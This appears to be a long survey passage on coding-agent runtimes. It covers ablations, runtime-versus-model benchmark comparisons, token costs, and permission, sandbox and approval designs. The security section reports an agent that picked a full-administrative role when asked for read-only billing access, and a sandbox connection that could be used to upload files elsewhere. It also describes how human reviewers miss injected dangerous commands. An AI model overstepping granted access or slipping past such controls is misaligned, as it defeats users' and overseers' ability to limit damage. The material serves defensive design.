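The largest Nemotron model solved more tasks on both benchmarks when it had only a shell, at about half the cost on SWE-bench and 30 percent less on Terminal-Bench. It combined several operations in one command and wrote larger pieces of code at a time. On SWE-bench, the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 to 54 lines, and it re-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

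With only a shell, Mistral gained 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench but lost 23.2 on SWE-bench. With all the tools available, it used the shell for 71.9 percent of its actions on Terminal-Bench and only 40.4 percent on SWE-bench. A model can therefore be good at running programs from a shell and still need typed tools to find and edit code in a large repository.

According to the paper's summary, models that are good with a shell can cost substantially less to run when it is their only tool. But only the largest Nemotron model was both cheaper and more successful on both benchmarks with the shell alone. Mistral cost more per task on Terminal-Bench, and Nemotron-3 120B cost slightly more on SWE-bench and considerably more on Terminal-Bench.

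Removing the typed tools also removed some safeguards. The file tools require the agent to read a file before changing it, and they check the code automatically after an edit. Edits made through the shell skip both steps, so the experiment compares two whole interfaces, including their instructions. Missing code checks can't explain most of Mistral's loss on SWE-bench, because 32.8 percent of its shell-only runs ended without any edit, compared with 1.2 percent when it had all the tools.

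### What one run per setting can show

Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the success rate on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs. Several differences in the table are smaller than that, and on Terminal-Bench one task is worth 1.1 points. Only five of the table's 16 comparisons with the full runtime passed the study's significance test, one for planning and four for tools.

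Both benchmarks consist of computer tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects. An agent that handles e-mail can't recover a lost detail by rerunning a test, so it might depend more on stored results. The study also kept the permission rules and the stuck detector on throughout, so it did not measure their contribution.

### Why separate effects need not add up

Suppose a runtime solves 60 of 100 tasks. Component *A* saves old test logs, and component *B* lets the model read saved logs. Adding *A* alone leaves the score at 60 because nothing reads the logs, and adding *B* alone leaves it at 60 because there are no logs to read. With both, the agent solves 70. If *S* is the score, the interaction between the components is

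*S*(*A* and *B*) − *S*(*A*) − *S*(*B*) + *S*(neither) = 70 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 10.

Suppose two components together add 10 points to the bare runtime, but neither adds anything alone. A researcher who tests them by adding each one alone would conclude that both are worthless. If the researcher instead removed one at a time from the full runtime, each would be credited with 10 points, or 20 in total.

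Components can also duplicate each other, as some seem to have done in Agentic Harness Engineering. For example, an instruction to run the tests before finishing and a guard that runs them automatically might each raise the score from 60 to 70 when used alone, and the score might still be 70 when both are used. Removing either one would then leave the score unchanged, but removing both would lower it to 60.

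*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an ablation's result depends on the configuration the component was removed from. Fan and colleagues tested planning only in the largest context window. The stored plan survives compaction, so planning might help more in a small window. Testing every combination of strategy, window, planning and tools would have taken 640 settings instead of 176.

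### Ablations outside coding

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, removed components from an agent both singly and together: cards with task knowledge, checks that block invalid actions, and the memory of earlier observations in the same task. The agent, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, carried out 241 simulated science experiments in an environment called ScienceWorld. The full system averaged 85.2 points out of 100.

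Removing one component lowered the score by 14.3 to 20.2 points, and the three losses add up to 49.3 points. Removing all three together lowered it by 47.5 points, so the effects were close to additive, probably because the components prevented different mistakes. Without the cards, the number of tasks with a factual error rose from 4 to 28. Without the checks, the number of tasks with a forbidden action rose from 0 to 30. Without the memory, the number of tasks with needless repeated observations rose from 14 to 48. Each reduced version ran only once.

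The same team found a different pattern on 32 simulated household tasks. Action checks raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 31, and adding a new set of cards then gave no improvement. The cards could have added at most one more completed task, so this result doesn't show how much they would help without the checks.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score but raised that of the 70-billion-parameter version, though each score in that comparison came from a single run.

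A formula that adds up the five effects explained 91.6 percent of the variation in the small model's scores. This is weaker evidence against interactions between components than it seems, because tools alone accounted for most of the variation. Each run had at most four steps, so the results may not apply to long tasks.

Success and cost can follow different patterns in the same system. *SimSkill* (2026) describes a traffic-simulation agent that solved 34 tasks without memory, 35 with stored facts, 37 with stored procedures and 38 with both, so the separate gains add up to the combined gain. But the median cost was $1.31 with facts alone, $1.41 with procedures alone and $0.78 with both.

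## How much changes when the whole runtime is swapped

An ablation can mislead when components duplicate or depend on one another. Swapping the whole runtime while the model stays fixed avoids that problem, and it is closer to the choice developers face when they pick a product. It also tests the claim that the runtime, and not the model alone, determines what an agent can do. The argument for that claim has two premises and a conclusion:

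1. A model can act only through a runtime, because a model call produces nothing but text.
2. When the weights stay fixed and the runtime changes, the results change.
3. Therefore, the ability to complete a task belongs to the model and the runtime together.

The first premise follows from what a model call is. The second is an empirical claim that doesn't specify how much the results change.

The conclusion can mean only that an agent needs a working runtime. It can also mean that the choice among working runtimes explains much of the variation in success. A violinist can't play without a violin, but it doesn't follow that the choice among good violins explains much of the difference between violinists. To tell the two readings apart, it helps to split an agent's score into parts:

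score = overall average + model effect + runtime effect + fit + noise

The fit is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular runtime, and the noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. The stronger reading holds only if the runtime effect and the fit are large compared with the model effect and the noise.

### Benchmarks that found large gaps

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose runtimes on 350 real software issues. It first compared two ways of connecting OpenClaw to the benchmark, both with the model GLM 5.1. In the minimal version, the model had to write its solution as a patch, a text that lists the changed lines in a strict format, and the agent solved 19.3 percent of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files while the benchmark's software produced the patch, and the agent solved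 71.2 percent.

Most of that gap came from formatting. The scoring software couldn't apply 69.1 percent of the patches in the minimal version, so the agent could have solved at most 30.9 percent of the tasks. It solved about 62 percent of the tasks whose patches could be applied, which is not far below its success rate in the full version.

Zheng and colleagues then connected seven runtimes properly and ran each one three times with each of three models. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

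| Runtime | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

The largest gap between runtimes is 24.3 points, with Qwen. But GenericAgent comes last with every model, and Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that an automatic method had improved using the same tasks. Without those two, the gaps for the three models are 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. Changing the model inside a single runtime makes a bigger difference than that, from 17.8 points in ZeroClaw to 33.0 in GenericAgent. GenericAgent was, however, the cheapest runtime with all three models.

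*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used broader work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. Software checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the ten models, the average score on 274 general tasks varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven runtimes. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a runtime called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

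The fit of that pairing is its actual score minus the score that the separate averages predict. Qwen averaged 52.8 over all runtimes, Goose averaged 62.5 over all models, and the overall average was 65.0. The predicted score is therefore 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3, and the actual score is about 24 points below that. Part of the gap arose because Qwen kept calling a tool for reading text files that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the shell. However, Yao and colleagues found calls to missing tools in only 33 of the 261 Qwen runs they inspected in Goose. In other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering the details instead of writing its plan to a file.

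Apart from such failures, matching runtimes to models brought little gain, even though six of the seven runtimes had the highest average score with at least one model. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best runtime for each model, then compared those choices with a single shared runtime on the remaining tasks. Choosing a runtime for each model changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so the choice matters somewhat more to a user who can't accept partial work.

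Liu and Han quote larger spreads from these two benchmarks, 27.4 points for *Claw-SWE-Bench* and 23.8 for *Harness-Bench*. They also quote a rise from 19.1 to 73.4 percent for the properly connected OpenClaw. These figures probably come from earlier versions of the papers. In the current *Harness-Bench*, the seven runtimes' averages over all models and tasks range only from 59.7 to 66.3.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

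Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of their smaller gaps could be noise. Liu and Han measured the noise by rerunning the same model in the same runtime on the same tasks, and used that as their baseline.

They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 of the others. They reran every model at least once, and five of them in all three runtimes.

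A task flips if one run passes it and the other fails it. If *b* tasks pass only in the first run and *c* only in the second, then for *n* tasks

flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*n* and difference in score = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

Suppose two runs attempt the same 45 tasks, and each passes three that the other fails. Their scores are equal, but six tasks have different outcomes, so the flip rate is 6/45, or 13 percent.

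On the 45 hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13 percent for both a rerun and a change of runtime, and 26 percent for a change of model. The edited files showed a similar pattern. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the sets of files that two runs edited, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a change of runtime and 0.74 after a change of model.

Equal flip rates suggest that no runtime has a large set of tasks that only it can solve, but they can't rule out a small advantage spread over many tasks. Suppose an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ* in one runtime and *qᵢ* in another, and runs are independent. The expected flip rate after a swap exceeds the average flip rate of reruns in the two runtimes by the mean of (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)² over all tasks. If one runtime were 5 points more likely to solve every task, the excess would be only 0.05²,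 or 0.25 points, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. If the runtimes instead differed only on 5 percent of the tasks, which one always solved and the other never did, the excess would be 5 points.

The scores on the larger set of tasks are better evidence about small advantages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with scores from reruns after a comma.

| Runtime | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
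|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Claude Code sends the most text with every step and mini-SWE-agent the least. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. It was 1.4 to 1.8 points behind with the two Qwen models and 1.6 to 2.0 points ahead with the other two, but for a single model the data can usually rule out only differences of more than about 5 points.

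A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three runtimes scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. A researcher who had done only the second run could have reported the 3.4-point gap as an effect of the runtime.

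Liu and Han found no clear winner outside software repair either. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each runtime on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the results rule out differences of more than 2 points between runtimes. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other. These tests used only one model, so the results may not hold for other models.

### Pairings in which the runtime mattered

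The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points lower than in the other two runtimes on the larger set. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and didn't prompt the model to continue after it reached the limit. This ended the run on 34 tasks, and the agent failed 33 of them. Claude Code cut off responses on 52 tasks, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit.

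Liu and Han tested this explanation in several ways. When they left out tasks on which either run had hit a limit or been lost, OpenCode's deficit shrank to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. When they raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076). Giving OpenCode Claude Code's continuation prompt brought no detectable gain. The cut-off responses probably explain part of the deficit, but the tests don't show that they explain all of it.

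OpenCode did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs with OpenCode, and 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 23. It is the largest of 21 comparisons on those tasks, so chance has probably exaggerated it. On the larger set, the results for this model with the two runtimes differed by less than 2 points.

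### Tokens, cost and time

Changing the runtime often affects cost more than success rate, though the size of the effect depends on the model. This table shows the average cost per task in Liu and Han's first runs, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose figures average two runs.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
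| HY4-Preview, hard tasks | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

In the rerun with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive runtime cost 4.0 times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable improvement. Over both runs, the agent solved 41 of 90 tasks in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode.

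The preamble is one cause of the differences. Liu and Han measured preambles of about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted about 12,800 tokens in a later release of Claude Code and 11,400 in Codex. Tool descriptions take up about two thirds of Claude Code's preamble. The two counts for Claude Code used different versions and methods, so they don't show that the preamble has become shorter.

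The other causes are the number of steps and what the runtime keeps in the history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps per task and sent an average of 75,300 tokens with each, or 6.6 million in total. mini-SWE-agent took 80 steps and sent an average of 45,900 tokens with each, or 3.7 million in total. Claude Code's longer preamble accounts for about 1.4 million of the extra 2.9 million tokens, and much of the rest appears to be the reasoning it retains. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest preamble, because it needed 141 steps against 104 for Claude Code.

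Other studies report similar success rates with much larger differences in cost. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code sent a fixed prefix 12 to 15 times as long as Pi's, took 2 to 7 times as many turns, and cost 5 to 30 times as much per success. Their tasks may have been too easy to show a difference in ability, since agents with the unmodified prompt succeeded 96.5 percent of the time in one part of the study.

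Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between runtimes, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They list differences in token accounting as one possible cause, which deserves more weight than they give it.

With one of the models, Goose solved 48 percent of the tasks and reported 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 per attempt. Over 18 turns, that is only 750 tokens per turn. A runtime that resends its preamble and history every turn would normally use far more, so Goose's counter probably missed part of the input. In *Harness-Bench*, which used different tasks, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode averaged 331,000.

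The price also depends on how the runtime connects to the provider. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same machine-learning job would cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, with the same model from the same provider. Most of the gap came from differences in the share of input that the provider could read from its cache. A different connection could therefore change the gap even if the model and runtime stayed the same.

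The pattern also appears outside coding. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven models on everyday tasks and found that the runtime had a small overall effect on success. But Claude Code used 500,000 input tokens per run, while Pi used 192,000. The median run took 1.31 minutes in Pi and 2.86 minutes in OpenClaw.

### Runtimes compared with models

HarnessTax tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on samples of 30 tasks. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the runtime changed the cost far more than the success rate. In Agents' Last Exam, according to Liu and Han, scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five runtimes with the model fixed, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models with the runtime fixed.

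Twelve results usually have a wider range than five, even if the underlying variation is the same. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 3.3 standard deviations for twelve and 2.3 for five, so the larger number of models would by itself make their range about 1.4 times that of the runtimes. The actual ratio is 3.4, so the models in this test seem to have differed more than the runtimes did, though most results came from single runs. The ratio also depends on which models the researchers included, since equally strong models would have had a narrower range.

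### Is there a floor?

The large and small effects might be consistent if a runtime must provide some minimum for a given model and task. An agent whose runtime falls short of that minimum would fail many tasks it could otherwise solve, but improving a runtime that already meets it would change the success rate only a little.

Several of the largest losses fit this idea. OpenClaw's first connection to the benchmark produced patches that the scoring software couldn't apply, OpenCode failed to read SWE-Lego's tool calls, and runs overflowed Fan and colleagues' smallest context window.

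"Below the floor" has to be defined by something other than a low score, or the idea is circular. One way to test it is to count failures such as unreadable tool calls, unusable patches or cut-off responses, then check whether the gap shrinks when those failures are removed. For OpenClaw, better patches closed most of the gap. For Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, leaving out the runs that hit a limit cut the gap roughly in half.

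Other results fit less well. GenericAgent scored about 10 points below Hermes even with the two models that did best, and Zheng and colleagues report no failure of this kind that would explain the gap. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no known mechanical cause either. Changing how context was managed also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, although the agent could act in the games under both settings. Retained reasoning could count as part of the floor for long games, but then the floor would depend heavily on the task.

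The effect of swapping the runtime also depends on the model. In *Harness-Bench*, Goose worked about as well as the leading runtimes for most models, but very badly for Qwen3.8-27B. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less from one runtime to another (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). Stronger models may find ways around a missing tool or an awkward format. The effect seems to shrink gradually as models get stronger rather than drop sharply at some threshold, with the largest losses where a runtime lacks something a particular model needs.

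The differences between Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode may be small because their developers have already solved the same basic problems. All three are mature programs that have been tested on tasks much like these. Comparing three working runtimes can't measure how much that earlier work helped, so the small differences don't show that work on runtimes is wasted.

The evidence supports the claim that an agent needs a suitable runtime, but not that the choice among mature coding runtimes usually explains much of the difference in success. In the studies that varied both the model and the runtime, the model generally mattered more, with exceptions for particular pairings. Most of this evidence comes from tasks that an agent can attempt in isolation and a program can score. The runtime could matter more in work that lasts for weeks, which depends more on memory and recovery from interruptions.

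### What a comparison should report

A runtime's name isn't enough to identify it, because the software changes so often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source runtimes averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They tested 35 consecutive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate didn't improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

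With 50 tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also measured only bug fixing, and a new release may add functions that those tasks don't use. But the rise in token use matters to anyone who updates automatically. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users who see an agent get worse after an update tend to blame the model.

Older software can also be cheaper to run. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, where it solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the newer release. The old release cost $0.73 per task and the new one $1.51 to $1.83. The old release was cheaper because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default, so changing the version also changed how much the model reasoned.

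A comparison that others can interpret should therefore state:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort, and the version and changed settings of the runtime;
- how the runtime connects to the model and the benchmark, and how the agent submits its work;
- the limits on steps, time, response length and context, and how many runs ended at each one;
- what the agent could reach on the network and in the files it received;
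- the cost per solved task, with the prices used and the share of input read from the cache;
- the results of reruns, with an interval for each difference.

Network access can change an agent's score without changing its skill. When Liu and Han let agents use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They succeeded in 96 percent of the attempts where they found it, and in 71 percent of those where they didn't use the network. The fix can also be available offline. Zheng and colleagues found that some project folders still contained later versions of the code, including the correct fix. After they deleted those versions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.0 points lower on the affected benchmark.

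The number of reruns depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. If results from identical runs have a standard deviation σ, and the true difference between two agents is δ, each agent needs about

*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7·σ²/δ²

runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the probability that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one, and its typical standard deviation was 0.0107. The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095.

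A researcher would need about 72 runs of each agent to detect a difference of 0.005 with that much noise. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data, comparing three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Three runs were still useful to someone who only wanted a better program, because they could keep the best result that followed the rules without knowing which agent was better on average.

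## Permissions and isolation: what the agent is allowed to do

Agents in two runtimes can solve the same share of tasks but differ greatly in how much damage they could do. The difference depends on their permissions, which are easy to confuse with their abilities and instructions.

An agent has an ability if it could perform an action when nothing blocked it. The invoicing agent can upload code because the model knows the command and has a shell. An instruction, such as "Never upload to the main branch" in the project notes, is text in the model's input and only makes such an upload less likely. A permission can block the upload because software outside the model enforces it. Anthropic likewise states in its Claude Code documentation that prompts and note files influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the runtime allows.

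The distinction matters when the three conflict. If the notes forbid an upload but no rule blocks it, a single bad model output can cause it. If a rule blocks an upload that the user requested, the agent fails at a legitimate task even though the model made no mistake.

### The pull request at each gate

In the invoicing example, the model has fixed the date bug and outputs two commands. One uploads the fix to a new branch, which is a separate line of work in the repository, and the other opens the pull request. The commands have to pass five gates:

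1. Tool. The model needs a tool that can run the commands, in this case a shell. In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's input. A deny rule for certain commands leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls.

2. Rule. The runtime compares the commands with its allow, ask and deny rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex similarly applies the strictest rule that matches, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In this project, an ask rule covers uploads.

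3. Approval. The developer can approve the commands once, save a rule that approves similar commands in future, or refuse.

4. Sandbox. The operating system checks whether the command may connect to the server that hosts the repository. This gate isn't always independent of the previous one, because in Codex an approved command can run outside the sandbox.

5. Credentials. The server accepts the upload only with a valid credential, such as an access token. In the web version of Claude Code, the real token stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that uploads go through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The proxy checks a more limited credential and the name of the branch, and only then attaches the real token.

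The table shows a possible policy for the invoicing project. The last column gives a limit that would still apply if the rule were missing or wrong.

| Action | Rule | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch issue 214 | Allow | The token for the issue tracker is read-only |
| Edit `dates.py` | Allow | The sandbox permits writes only in the project folder |
| Run the tests | Allow | The sandbox gives the tests no network access |
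| Download a new library | Ask | The proxy connects only to listed sites |
| Upload the fix and open the pull request | Ask | The proxy accepts uploads to one branch |
| Upload to the main branch | Deny | The proxy rejects every other branch |
| Change a customer's record | Deny | The sandbox contains no password for the customer database |

### Isolating files, networks and processes

File isolation limits which folders a process can read or change. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex also makes some folders inside the writable area read-only. One of them is `.codex`, so a command in the sandbox can't change the agent's project settings.

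Preventing an agent from changing files doesn't prevent it from reading them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost any file on the computer, whatever its settings. This is one institution's experience and conflicts with OpenAI's documentation, but it shows why users should test a limit before relying on it.

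Network isolation limits which servers a process can contact. OpenAI keeps network access off by default in Codex's standard sandbox. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy that permits approved sites and prompts the user about new ones.

Approving a site can give an agent more access than the developer intended. Anthropic had to let Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside report showed that the agent could use the same connection to upload files to someone else's account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the fix, in which the proxy now also checks that each request carries the session's own token.

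Process isolation limits which other programs a command can see or affect. On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap to give a command its own view of the users and processes on the machine. Claude Code's sandbox applies its limits to a command and any program it starts, which matters because a test suite may start dozens. A container usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own. A process that took full control inside a virtual machine would still have to break out of it to reach the host.

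Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. An agent with an open network connection could send out secret files, and an agent that can change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. It then moved the agent loop outside and ran only code inside, so the agent could still respond and help find the fault. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterward, but these don't provide live monitoring.

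### Least privilege and narrow credentials

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle applies whether or not a program is malicious, so it suits agents, which can cause harm through a misunderstanding as easily as through an attack.

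For the invoicing task, the agent needs to read one issue, change one folder and upload to one branch. It doesn't need the developer's own token, which might open every repository in the company. A narrow credential limits what a mistake can affect, and if it expires after an hour, anyone who copies it has at most an hour to use it. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a token for one session that Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's own credentials.

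Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because nobody knows in advance which steps a task will take. A developer can start with few privileges and add more on request, but someone has to judge each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic reviewer blocked the action.

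United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* recommends that institutions apply least privilege to an agent's tools and document how they limit its credentials. This would let a buyer compare two agents by what they can access as well as by their benchmark scores.

### Why command wording is a weak basis for a rule

Writing a rule for shell commands means predicting what a command will do from its text. The prediction can be wrong because commands with different text can do the same thing, and what a single command does can change between runs. For example, a command that runs the tests executes whatever code the test files contain at that moment.

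Runtimes reduce the problem by analyzing the text of a command. If one line joins several commands, Claude Code checks each one and runs the line without a prompt only if they all pass. Codex splits a line only when it is a simple chain of plain commands. If the line uses more complex shell features, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single command. Anthropic still cautions that a rule for shell commands covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

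The operating system checks a process when it tries to open a file or make a connection, so the wording of the command makes no difference. But a sandbox may not cover every route to a file. As the University of Vermont explains in its guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach the same file through a built-in file tool or a shell command. The sandbox limits the shell command, while the runtime's permission rules govern the file tool, so a user who wants to protect a file has to restrict both.

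The operating system also can't judge what an action means. It can confine edits to the project folder but can't distinguish a correct edit to `dates.py` from one that gives American customers the wrong dates. Rules based on text express some policies better, such as requiring approval for a pull request, and they catch many ordinary mistakes. Their weakness matters most when they are the only protection.

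### Permission systems in eleven runtimes

The source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues shows how differently developers combine these controls. The table summarizes, for each runtime, what can stop an action before it runs and what isolation is included.

| Runtime | Checks and limits | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Limits on cost, steps and time; optional confirmation by the user | Optional container or Bubblewrap |
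| Aider | Confirmation by the user | None |
| Pi | Almost none; users can add extensions | None by default |
| OpenClaw | Access rights for each connection; approval for some actions | None |
| Mistral Vibe | A setting of always, ask or never for each tool, plus patterns for sensitive files | None |
| OpenCode | Rules that analyze commands but allow most actions inside the project | None |
| Hermes | Patterns for dangerous commands; optional reviewing model | Depends on where the user runs the commands |
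| OpenHands | Risk ratings from the model and from separate checks | Container, remote or cloud workspace |
| Gemini CLI | Four approval modes, from read-only to approving everything | Sandbox on three operating systems |
| Claude Code | Rules, a reviewing model and prompts to the user | Optional sandbox |
| Codex | Rules, user-defined checks, a reviewing model and approval by the user | Sandbox on three operating systems |

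mini-SWE-agent's limits restrict how long an agent can act, but not what it can do. An agent with a limit of 50 steps could delete the project in the first one. This may be acceptable for a benchmark that runs in a disposable container, but not on a developer's own computer.

In OpenHands, the model can rate the risk of its own actions. A model that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge the risk, so OpenHands can combine this rating with fixed checks and use the most severe result. If one of the checks breaks, OpenHands treats the risk as high.

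Hermes has 12 patterns for detecting especially destructive commands, such as one that would erase the whole disk. These patterns stay active even when the user turns off all approvals. But they match only the text of a command, and Hermes has no isolation of its own when it runs commands directly on the user's machine.

Codex has the most layers. Its rule files can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. If the reviewing model takes too long or returns an unreadable answer, the command doesn't run.

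Pi's developers deliberately omit a sandbox, arguing that users could easily mistake a partial one for real protection. This is a fair objection to weak sandboxes, but it doesn't help users who never add the isolation that Pi leaves to them. Barbaste and colleagues compared the systems' designs without attacking the systems, so the number of layers doesn't measure how secure a system is.

### What people catch when they approve actions

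An approval prompt works only if someone reads it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of prompts, and later reported 97 percent. It attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that human reviewers are fatigued. If only 1 percent of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 percent. A better test of fatigue is whether people notice a dangerous request.

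Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Once per coding session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

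Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total very little, to 943.

The result may exaggerate how careless developers are, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it published the figures when it made automatic review the default. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that relying on prompts as the main protection would be unwise.

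People review some requests more actively. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they seem to read it. In the invoicing task, one prompt that shows the complete change before the pull request is likely to get more attention than 50 prompts about single commands.

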